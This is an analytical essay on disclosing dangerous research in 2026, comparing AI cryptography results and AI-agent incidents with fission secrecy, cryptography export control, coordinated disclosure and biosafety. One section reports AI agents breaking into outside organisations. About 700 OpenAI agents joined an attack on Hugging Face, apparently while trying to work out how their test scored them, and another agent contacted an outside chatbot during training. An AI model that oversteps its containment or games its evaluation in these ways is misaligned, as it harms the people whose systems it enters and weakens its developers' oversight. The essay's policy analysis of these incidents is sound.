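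On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories were holding back one or more major results in cryptography. He later said that a coming announcement wouldn't endanger deployed systems, but a more frightening version of the claim had already spread. On 29 November Elon Musk said, without offering evidence, that he had heard a rumour from a few people that a laboratory had broken RSA-2048, which still protects much of the web.

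CIRG, a group that advises people on how to disclose a broken code, launched its website the same day. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to it, and many people took this as a hint. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), he then explained that CIRG was independent and that he wasn't announcing anything. Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the RSA claim, and two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing.

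The best reassurance came from Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer outside the company who had obtained a draft. He wrote on 30 November that the result was very significant but had nothing to do with RSA. So that he could later prove he had seen the paper, he posted a hash of its title, a short code computed from the text. A hash hides a title only if nobody can guess the title. Within an hour another researcher had produced a title that matched the hash and named the lattices in question, according to Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit \$58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026).

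The rumours also affected investors. Bitcoin fell to about \$58,000 that afternoon, about 25% below its price at the start of the month, although it had already been falling, so the rumours can't explain all of the loss. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% the same day, on talk about encryption and reports that an announcement was coming. There is no sign that Anthropic planned this, but a listed company has a strong reason to end such speculation quickly, because investors could otherwise suspect it of profiting from the uncertainty.

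### Whether the secrecy was justified

Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, objected that the result put nobody's data at risk, so Anthropic had "little reason to keep it secret for so long", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left strangers to tell people that their cryptocurrency was safe, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken* reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's cybersecurity agency, called the handling a circus and blamed governments as well as the companies for leaving the rumours unanswered.

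Anthropic had good reasons to ask experts before publishing. Its own staff had needed a month to check the AES result, and a mistaken claim that the new standards were failing could have persuaded organisations to stay with RSA, which is less safe. Two weeks of outside review is short by academic standards. Anthropic also had to find out whether the method could be extended to real systems before it could honestly reassure anyone.

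None of this required Anthropic to keep the subject secret. On 16 November, or a few days later once reviewers agreed, it could have announced that it had a theoretical result about lattices, that the result didn't affect RSA or any system in use, and that papers would follow by the end of the month. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, similarly argued that when results are too dangerous to publish, researchers should at least name the affected algorithms and describe the scale of the problem. In the same post, covered by CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances*, he complained that hints had turned cryptography into a "toxic social game" in which people compete for a better place in the chain of leaks. Critics of infohazard policies had made much the same complaint about the status people gained from secrets inside alignment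 organisations.

Buterin's rule would have worked well for the lattice papers, but it is harder to apply to a dangerous discovery, because naming the algorithm tells skilled attackers where to look (an idea hazard). Also, if a company promptly denies every false rumour, people will read its silence about the next one as confirmation. Companies can avoid this only by agreeing on a policy before they have anything to hide.

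### The discovery that remained secret

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that frontier AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but didn't name the companies, the systems or the attack. The NSA still recommended ML-KEM and ML-DSA as replacements, so this was apparently a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by The Register that British officials confirmed an undisclosed finding existed but said there was no immediate threat.

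Official statements gave conflicting impressions. The NSA described a "significant threat" but, in a joint statement with two other US agencies, denied any "immediate and widespread threat". That night Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others urged everyone to change their encryption as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". Reuters journalists reported in *US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'* that they couldn't reconcile these statements.

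Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offered a plausible way to do so. Nobody had told it what the discovery was, but its engineers assumed that a well-funded state might now be able to break at least one widely used system. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* describes this possibility as an "immediate but narrow threat" to a few valuable targets.

Outside experts began to work out the secret within hours. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the NSA's wording with its earlier guidance and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which most web connections use to agree on keys, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced. The NSA had already specified larger curves and long RSA keys in 2025, so he would have expected the same list even without a new attack.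 He is right that the wording can't settle the question, but attackers could read the advisory as closely as Valsorda did, so leaving out an algorithm's name may keep it secret for only a few hours.

The partial warning still had practical benefits. Cloudflare brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Mozilla decided to prefer a larger elliptic curve wherever post-quantum protection wasn't available. Post-quantum encryption already covered 52% of the secure connections that Firefox started, and wider use depended mainly on servers run by others. In the terms that Shevlane and Dafoe proposed in 2020, a good defence exists but is slow to deploy everywhere, which supports warning people early and publishing the method later. Delaying publication can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded,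 hoping to decrypt them later.

Murray's objection therefore applies to the lattice papers but not to this discovery. While the papers and the discovery were both secret, the public could hardly tell which was harmless and which was serious.

| Result | Who knew before the public | What the public received | Danger to systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | HAWK's authors, US government and some companies | Full paper and working code | None, since nobody had deployed it |
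| Lattice papers | Outside cryptographers and US government | Four papers and machine-checked proofs | None at present |
| Undisclosed discovery | US government and some companies | Advice to change encryption | Unknown, though officials deny a widespread threat |

### Mathematics from unreleased models

Publishing pure mathematics rarely conflicts with security, so laboratories have shared it more freely. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

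Publishing the theorems while restricting the model is generous, since mathematicians can use the results without anyone getting a tool that might also break codes. But outsiders can't put their own questions to the model or see how often it failed. OpenAI also chose what to publish, so the collection is poor evidence of how reliable the model is.

Mathematicians must also find time to check the work. Checking all 722 manuscripts would take about 120 person-years if each needed two people for a month, as Anthropic's AES result did. Lean can do much of this checking, but someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

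Anthropic had a similar problem in November, when one of its researchers, Levent Alpöge, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. James Maynard of Oxford called it a historic milestone. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found the four-page account messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before releasing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. A confusing proof mostly wastes other mathematicians' time, but a confusing claim about encryption can lead a bank to change its systems needlessly or fail to make a change it needs. It is reasonable to publish mathematics early and correct it in public, but to ask outside experts to look at cryptography before it is published.

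### How companies reported their agents' break-ins

When an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers, the owner needs to know quickly so they can remove it, change passwords and warn customers. Other developers also need to know, because they may be running similar tests. The company responsible has reasons to wait, including embarrassment, lawsuits and the need to find out what happened. The table summarises the main incidents of 2026, with a dash where news reports don't give a date.

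| Incident | Event | Discovery and notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; detailed reports followed on 26 August |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | — | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | — | By 25 September |
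| An OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI stopped the training run | By 25 September |
| Incidents at Google and Meta | — | — | After the Hugging Face attack |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. A rule requiring OpenAI to report within a day of discovery would not have shortened that delay, because OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to report. Developers therefore need monitoring that detects such behaviour as well as a promise to disclose it. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches more than three months after the earliest of them. Without a discovery date, it is unclear how much of that time passed before Anthropic knew of the problem and how much it spent investigating or deciding what to say.

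OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, published reports on the same day as OpenAI's own. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It thought that they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them. Some later accounts were less precise. dpa-AFX, for example, described a swarm of more than 1,200 agents breaking out and compromising Hugging Face's servers, without separating those that joined the attack from the rest.

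Senator Josh Hawley then opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, and on 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed an investigation of several AI companies. Unlike invited evaluators, government investigators can require a company to hand over documents. But they tend to work slowly and in private, so other developers may learn little from them in time to prevent a similar accident.

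### The request for a public incident register

In October, 463 AI experts from 34 countries signed an open letter about these failures. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. They asked companies to keep models with strong hacking abilities on computers with no connection to outside networks, a practice called air gapping, until safer ways of giving the models internet access became standard. They also wanted governments and experts to set up an international body to develop those standards. Companies would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record and eventually publish them.

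Air gapping would probably have prevented many of the incidents in the table, but it conflicts with how companies use and sell these models. An agent without a network connection can't repair a customer's website or look anything up. The signatories allowed for this by making isolation the starting point rather than a permanent rule. The request is still much more demanding for companies than the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July, because it would change their work immediately.

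Under the proposal for a register, reports would "eventually" become public. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help people who want to cause an escape, and it could enter the training data of later models. Keeping the report confidential at first would let developers fix the weakness before a public version appears. But without a deadline, companies could keep a report confidential for years.

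The body would also need to define an incident clearly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the monitor, classifies the July cryptography research as a hazard, partly because future quantum computers combined with AI might break Bitcoin's cryptography. Bitcoin doesn't use HAWK, and the purpose of NIST's competition is to find such flaws before anyone deploys a scheme. A register that lists successful safety checks beside real break-ins could discourage companies from publishing the checks.

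The proposed body could avoid this by recording only cases where a system acted outside the limits its developer had set. For each case it could require four dates: when the event happened, when the developer discovered it, when the developer told those affected, and when the developer told the public. Companies could supply these dates without revealing anything useful to an attacker, and readers could see from them whether a late report came from poor monitoring or from a decision to wait.

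## Comparison with nuclear physics, cryptography and computer security

Physicists, cryptographers and security engineers argued about dangerous publications decades before AI companies existed. Alignment researchers have studied the physicists most closely. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a 72-page case study of the physicist Leo Szilard, which MIRI commissioned from Katja Grace. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a wider history.

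Four questions help compare these fields with AI: who decides what to withhold, at what stage of the work they decide, what obliges people who disagree to comply, and what the result was.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. If each split releases more than one neutron, and enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction grows by itself. Szilard had imagined such a chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. After German chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938, he realised that a bomb might be possible if each fission released enough neutrons. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep the number of neutrons secret.

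In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both had wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

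On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked withholding it but accepted the majority's wishes, and the group asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington promised their support, as did Niels Bohr, with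 some doubts.

Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact to withhold publication. He believed in open science, and he didn't believe everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands. An American news service had already reported a related result, which the French mistakenly thought was the same as their own discovery.

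On 22 April his group published its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries soon had official research programmes.

Szilard had an idea for dealing with researchers who refused to withhold their results. When Fermi said there was no secret left to keep, Szilard argued that the Americans should keep withholding anyway, because they could read Joliot-Curie's results while he couldn't read theirs, and he would eventually have to join. This might have worked on a group that cared about staying ahead, but Columbia gave up within days, so nobody tried it.

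Secrecy might not have lasted long anyway. Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. Detecting the neutrons was much harder, and Weart found that only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were then doing that kind of experiment. Even these two groups couldn't agree to keep their results secret.

### From voluntary review to the law of 1946

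Szilard continued to withhold his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper on how a reactor could make a new bomb material, later named plutonium. He also suggested compensating young physicists who gave up publications, since they hadn't yet built reputations. But in June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, by Berkeley physicists who hadn't seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication.

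Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, set up a review system through one of its committees. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Committee members reviewed the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the others only to a limited group of researchers. Journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates and a note acknowledging the writers' public spirit. Within a few weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission without any order from the government.

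Breit had several advantages over Szilard. He held an official position, he needed only Americans to agree, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. He also protected authors' credit for their work. Above all, he proposed his plan while the German army was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

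*Physical Review* later printed some of the delayed work. According to APS News (2024), the journal's editor gave the president of the American Physical Society a list of 18 letters and articles and a chance to stop their publication. One of them, submitted in January 1941, reported signs of plutonium and was published in 1946.

In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy describes a steady progression from individual self-censorship to review by journals, then civilian government secrecy, then military secrecy by 1943. The people running each stage thought it would be temporary. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons and materials secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen with no access to government files, unless officials declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". According to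 *Export Control*, a history of the later cryptography rules, American courts have never ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

Many physicists opposed permanent secrecy. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how former members of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, argued that there was "no secret to be kept". In autumn 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to determine independently how the bomb worked and publish the details.

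Secrecy also revealed information. Ord writes that Soviet physicists guessed the Americans were building a bomb after well-known names disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, then removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned that the problem was important. A company that suddenly stops publishing on one subject risks drawing attention to it in the same way.

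### Whether the graphite secret misled Germany

The best-known argument for Szilard's secrecy concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor using ordinary uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found that it was very low. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to agree.

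In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured much stronger neutron absorption in graphite than the Americans had. German researchers gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart concluded that publishing the American number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord also treats the German result as a measuring error that the Germans never discovered, and *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, says Bothe rejected graphite because of his low value for the distance neutrons travel in it.

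Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account after translating 13 wartime German documents and recalculating the results. Both countries measured the distance $L$ that neutrons spread through a block of graphite and calculated the absorption from

$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of atoms in a given volume and $\sigma_s$ measures how readily carbon scatters neutrons. Both used a value for $\sigma_s$ of about 4 barns (the unit for such quantities), based on a measurement published in 1935. The modern value is 4.93. Since $\sigma_s$ is in the denominator, both overestimated absorption by roughly a fifth. Corrected, Bothe's graphite absorbed 7.7 millibarns, down from his 9.2. This is still nearly twice the 4.1 of the graphite in Fermi's successful reactor of December 1942. Pure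 carbon absorbs about 3.2.

The difference came mainly from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly even at a few parts per million. Bothe had missed it, but Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found it a few months later. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the boron but decided that making purer graphite was practically impossible. Germany no longer received American petroleum coke, the best raw material, and was short of every kind of coke for making steel. The Americans had found exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite production the highest wartime priority.

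The Germans would therefore have learned little from the secret number that they didn't learn anyway. In 1939, Werner Heisenberg had predicted an absorption of 3.0 millibarns for pure carbon, the same figure that Fermi and Anderson obtained in 1940, probably through errors that cancelled. Soviet scientists even published a favourable result for graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940, according to Ord, but nobody in Germany seems to have noticed.

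Park and colleagues make a strong case that Germany was right to abandon the graphite it had. German physicists might have started looking for purer coke sooner if they had known Fermi's number in spring 1940, nearly two years before the army's decision, but that is harder to establish. MIRI is suitably cautious in its summary of Grace's study, saying that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme on average but may not have mattered, because the programme was far behind for other reasons.

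Secrecy may also have hurt the Germans. The army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's finding. AI companies that restrict results to a few teams could miss corrections in the same way.

#### Szilard as a policy adviser

The famous letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led only to a small, badly run committee, though it makes Szilard an appealing example for alignment researchers who want to warn governments. Ord calculates that the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and over a hundred times as much in the next three. The increase came after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent a report to Washington. The committee's chairman filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and a visitor from the British programme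 had to tell them in person.

Wellerstein thinks the letter probably didn't affect when the bomb was built. He considers Szilard's secrecy campaign more important, because it got physicists thinking about security and led to lasting institutions. Szilard had helped to interest the government in the bomb, but he had little say in what it did with it. He later opposed using the bomb on Japan because he feared an arms race.

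### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had very little competition from universities. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel. The NSA acknowledged that they had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified.

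In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose coming symposium included papers with worked examples of new codes (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Meyer warned that publishing such papers could break the law on arms exports. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, he considered publishing a paper on cryptography legally equivalent to exporting nuclear weapons. Reporters from *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, and the talks went ahead.

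The threat was credible. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that export law covered technical information as well as equipment, and that officials had applied it to scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might attend. The government could also order inventors not to disclose the contents of their patent applications. It issued such orders for two cryptographic inventions in 1978, then withdrew both after public protests.

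The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, first wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography. The agency's own history called the bill "dead on arrival", according to a passage quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). Inman then tried persuasion, and in 1981 a group that included representatives of mathematical and computing societies recommended voluntary review. Authors would send their papers to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold material, but they could ignore the request. Landau recounts in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the NSA also offered to fund research proposals that mathematicians had submitted to the civilian National Science Foundation. Funding them would have given the agency influence before anyone wrote a paper.

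Few cryptographers used the review scheme, and it did little to stop the field from growing. Its design resembled Breit's system, but there was no war to make people cooperate, and many good cryptographers worked abroad. Breit's committee consisted of physicists who wanted their colleagues to succeed, whereas the NSA had a conflict of interest as reviewer, because its job included reading other people's messages and strong public codes would make that harder. The agency also often couldn't explain an objection without revealing what it knew.

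Voluntary review also depended on everyone who saw a paper cooperating. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. But an outside reviewer had already received a copy, and it reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The government had more success controlling products. It classed strong encryption software as a munition, so American companies often had to weaken their software if they wanted to sell one version worldwide. For years, exported web browsers typically used 40-bit keys. These have about a trillion possible values, and an ordinary attacker with enough computers could break them. *Export Control* concludes that the rules reduced the use of cryptography inside the United States as well as abroad.

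By the 1990s businesses needed encryption to sell things online, foreign companies could supply it, and programmers were arguing in court that computer code was protected speech. The US government relaxed most of its export rules in 2000, but many websites continued to support the weakened "export-grade" encryption. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick these websites into using it, so a measure meant to help American intelligence was still leaving Americans exposed 15 years later.

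### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Computer security has the most routine system of the three fields, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw privately tells the company or volunteers who maintain the software (the vendor). The vendor confirms the flaw, then prepares and releases a repair (a patch). Users install the patch, and the finder then publishes an explanation. A coordinator can help if the finder can't reach the vendor or if many products share the flaw. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

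Disclosure deadlines exist because vendors used to ignore reports or take months to act on them. A vendor pays for the repair, while its customers suffer most of the harm from a break-in, so it has a reason to delay if nobody else knows about the flaw. In the 1990s many frustrated researchers published full details immediately, which made vendors act but left users defenceless until a patch was ready. A deadline puts pressure on the vendor while giving it time to write a patch.

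CERT normally publishes 45 days after first contacting the vendor, whether or not a patch exists, though it can change the date in unusual cases. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor fixes it in time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days. In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. Vitalik Buterin later asked cryptographers to do something similar.

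A disclosure deadline doesn't require the vendor's agreement. The researcher who found the flaw can publish without anyone's cooperation, and the vendor knows it. This makes a deadline much easier to enforce than a ban on publication, since Breit could keep results secret only if every author cooperated.

#### AI and the deadlines

AI systems that find flaws make these deadlines harder to meet. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws by April 2026. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in a program whose maintainers can repair two a day. After 90 days they will have repaired 180, and publishing on schedule would reveal the 820 that remain. Volunteer maintainers also have to sort real reports from false ones. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that billions of devices use, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving too many worthless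 reports, many written with AI.

This seems to call for longer deadlines, but attackers can use AI too. If an attacker has a chance $q$ of independently finding a particular flaw in any 30 days, the chance of finding it within $d$ days is $1-(1-q)^{d/30}$.

| Chance of discovery by an attacker in 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 15% | 27% |
| 30% | 41% | 66% |

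These percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Waiting 90 days adds little risk if attackers rarely find the same flaw, but even CERT's 45 days may be too long if they often do. Patches also create risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what changed, as Soviet readers did with the American report. If AI makes that comparison quick, the 30 days for installing a patch become more dangerous.

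No single deadline solves both problems. Finders could instead report the most serious flaws first, limit how many they send at once, and include tested patches. Whoever runs the model usually has more resources for this work than the volunteers do.

### How AI compares

| Field | Who decides | At what stage | What binds the unwilling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Each research group | Before printing | Nothing | One refusal ended the plan |
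| Fission, 1940 | A committee of physicists | When a journal receives the paper | Editors' cooperation and fear of the war | Nearly complete secrecy in the US within weeks |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1946 | US government | As soon as the information exists | Criminal law | Lasting secrecy, though the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Cryptography, from 1981 | The author, after hearing from the NSA | Before publication | Nothing for papers, export law for products | Few papers submitted, and most export limits gone by 2000 |
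| Computer security | The finder, after warning the vendor | After discovery, usually after a patch | The finder's freedom to publish | Routine publication, now under strain |
| AI, 2026 | Usually the developer | Usually after the work is complete | Little for papers, occasional government orders for models | Uneven, with motives that outsiders can't check |

Only a few companies can build frontier models, and in this respect AI resembles fission in 1939. But thousands of people write papers that could help those companies, and they can post preprints the same day without depending on one journal. A committee like Breit's would have no equivalent of *Physical Review* to work through, so it would need the agreement of the main laboratories and probably of the websites that host papers.

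Trained AI models are easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A physicist who stole the design of the bomb still had to enrich uranium or produce plutonium. Ord estimates that scientific work made up only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while about two thirds went on building facilities. Training a model is very expensive, but a thief who copies its weights has the finished system and needs only computers to run it. Model weights are more like encryption software, which spread around the world despite export law. An AI research paper lies in between, because the reader still has to pay for training.

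Coordinated disclosure suits weaknesses that someone can fix, such as a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards. As Shevlane and Dafoe argued after GPT-2, much misuse of AI has no such fix. There is also no fix for a technique that makes all models more capable.

Money already mattered in 1939, when Joliot-Curie worried about funding for nuclear power, and in the 1990s software companies helped defeat the export rules on cryptography. AI companies have far more money at stake, and they gain from restricting papers as well as from selling products. Cryptographers distrusted the NSA's reviews because of its conflict of interest. A laboratory that reviews its own results also has a conflict of interest, so it has good reason to bring in outsiders, as Anthropic did with its lattice papers.

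**Control of a key material.** By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, according to Ord, though low-grade ore was too common for this to work forever. Advanced AI chips are the nearest equivalent. Very few private companies can make them, and the US government already restricts exports. The graphite case suggests that such controls can matter more than keeping a number secret, because Germany knew roughly what it needed and couldn't get it. But AI developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen at a comparable rate.

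Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, reviewed these fields and biology to find practices that AI laboratories could borrow. They recommend review boards drawn from a laboratory's safety and security teams, a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each release, and private repositories that record when somebody made a discovery. Szilard and Breit offered physicists essentially the same thing as the repository, a way to keep credit for a discovery without publishing it. A repository would be easy to set up and would remove one legitimate reason to publish quickly. It would do much less to delay publication by a company that wants to attract customers, or by a researcher who, like Joliot-Curie, doesn't believe that everyone else will wait.

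## Comparison with biology

Biologists have argued about whether to do an experiment at all more often than physicists, cryptographers and security engineers, who mostly argued about what to do with results they already had. Biologists' attempts to restrict finished papers had little success, and most American rules now apply when a scientist seeks funding.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria that would copy it. Nobody knew whether such bacteria could cause disease if they escaped. In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until the hazards had been evaluated. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability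 to make toxins, and the second would use DNA from animal viruses.

The 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique, so some of those asking for a halt were giving up their own experiments. They didn't ask anyone to stop publishing, and they described the danger openly because the colleagues who would read the letter were the most likely to cause an accident.

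In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Estimated risk | Experiments it covered | Main precautions |
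|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Dangers that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism unlikely to be much more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | A significant potential for disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, host bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
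| High | Potentially severe damage | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened hosts |

Participants put particular trust in the weakened hosts, which they thought could make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". They still deferred a few experiments that no existing facility could safely contain, including some with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. They wanted the strictest precautions at the start and expected to relax them if the dangers proved smaller than they feared.

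These recommendations were voluntary, but they became the model for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry. From 1976, scientists had to follow the guidelines to keep their NIH grants. Companies that paid for their own research could choose whether to comply. The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 also adopted voluntary principles, but no funder then made grants depend on them.

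Some biologists thought the precautions were excessive. According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later complained that his colleagues were deferring research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". Other critics objected to who had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy pointed out in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda.

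The narrow agenda probably helped participants reach agreement in four days, but it left out people who had no stake in the research but would suffer from an accident. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at its universities for several months while a panel of residents examined it. The panel let the work continue with extra safeguards, which suggests involving the public doesn't have to lead to a ban.

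### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference that his team had altered the virus so it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result. The US government had funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

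The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. It thought that possible benefits, such as better vaccines and monitoring of wild birds, didn't justify the risk of full publication, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board had no legal power over the journals and little experience with such cases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, count only one earlier ruling, in 2005, when the board quickly supported publishing work on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus.

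Researchers with a good reason to see the missing details were supposed to get them privately. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in many countries, send them the details, and make sure they didn't pass them on. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes a board member, Ken Berns, as saying that there was no good international mechanism for this and "no agency was willing to take it on".

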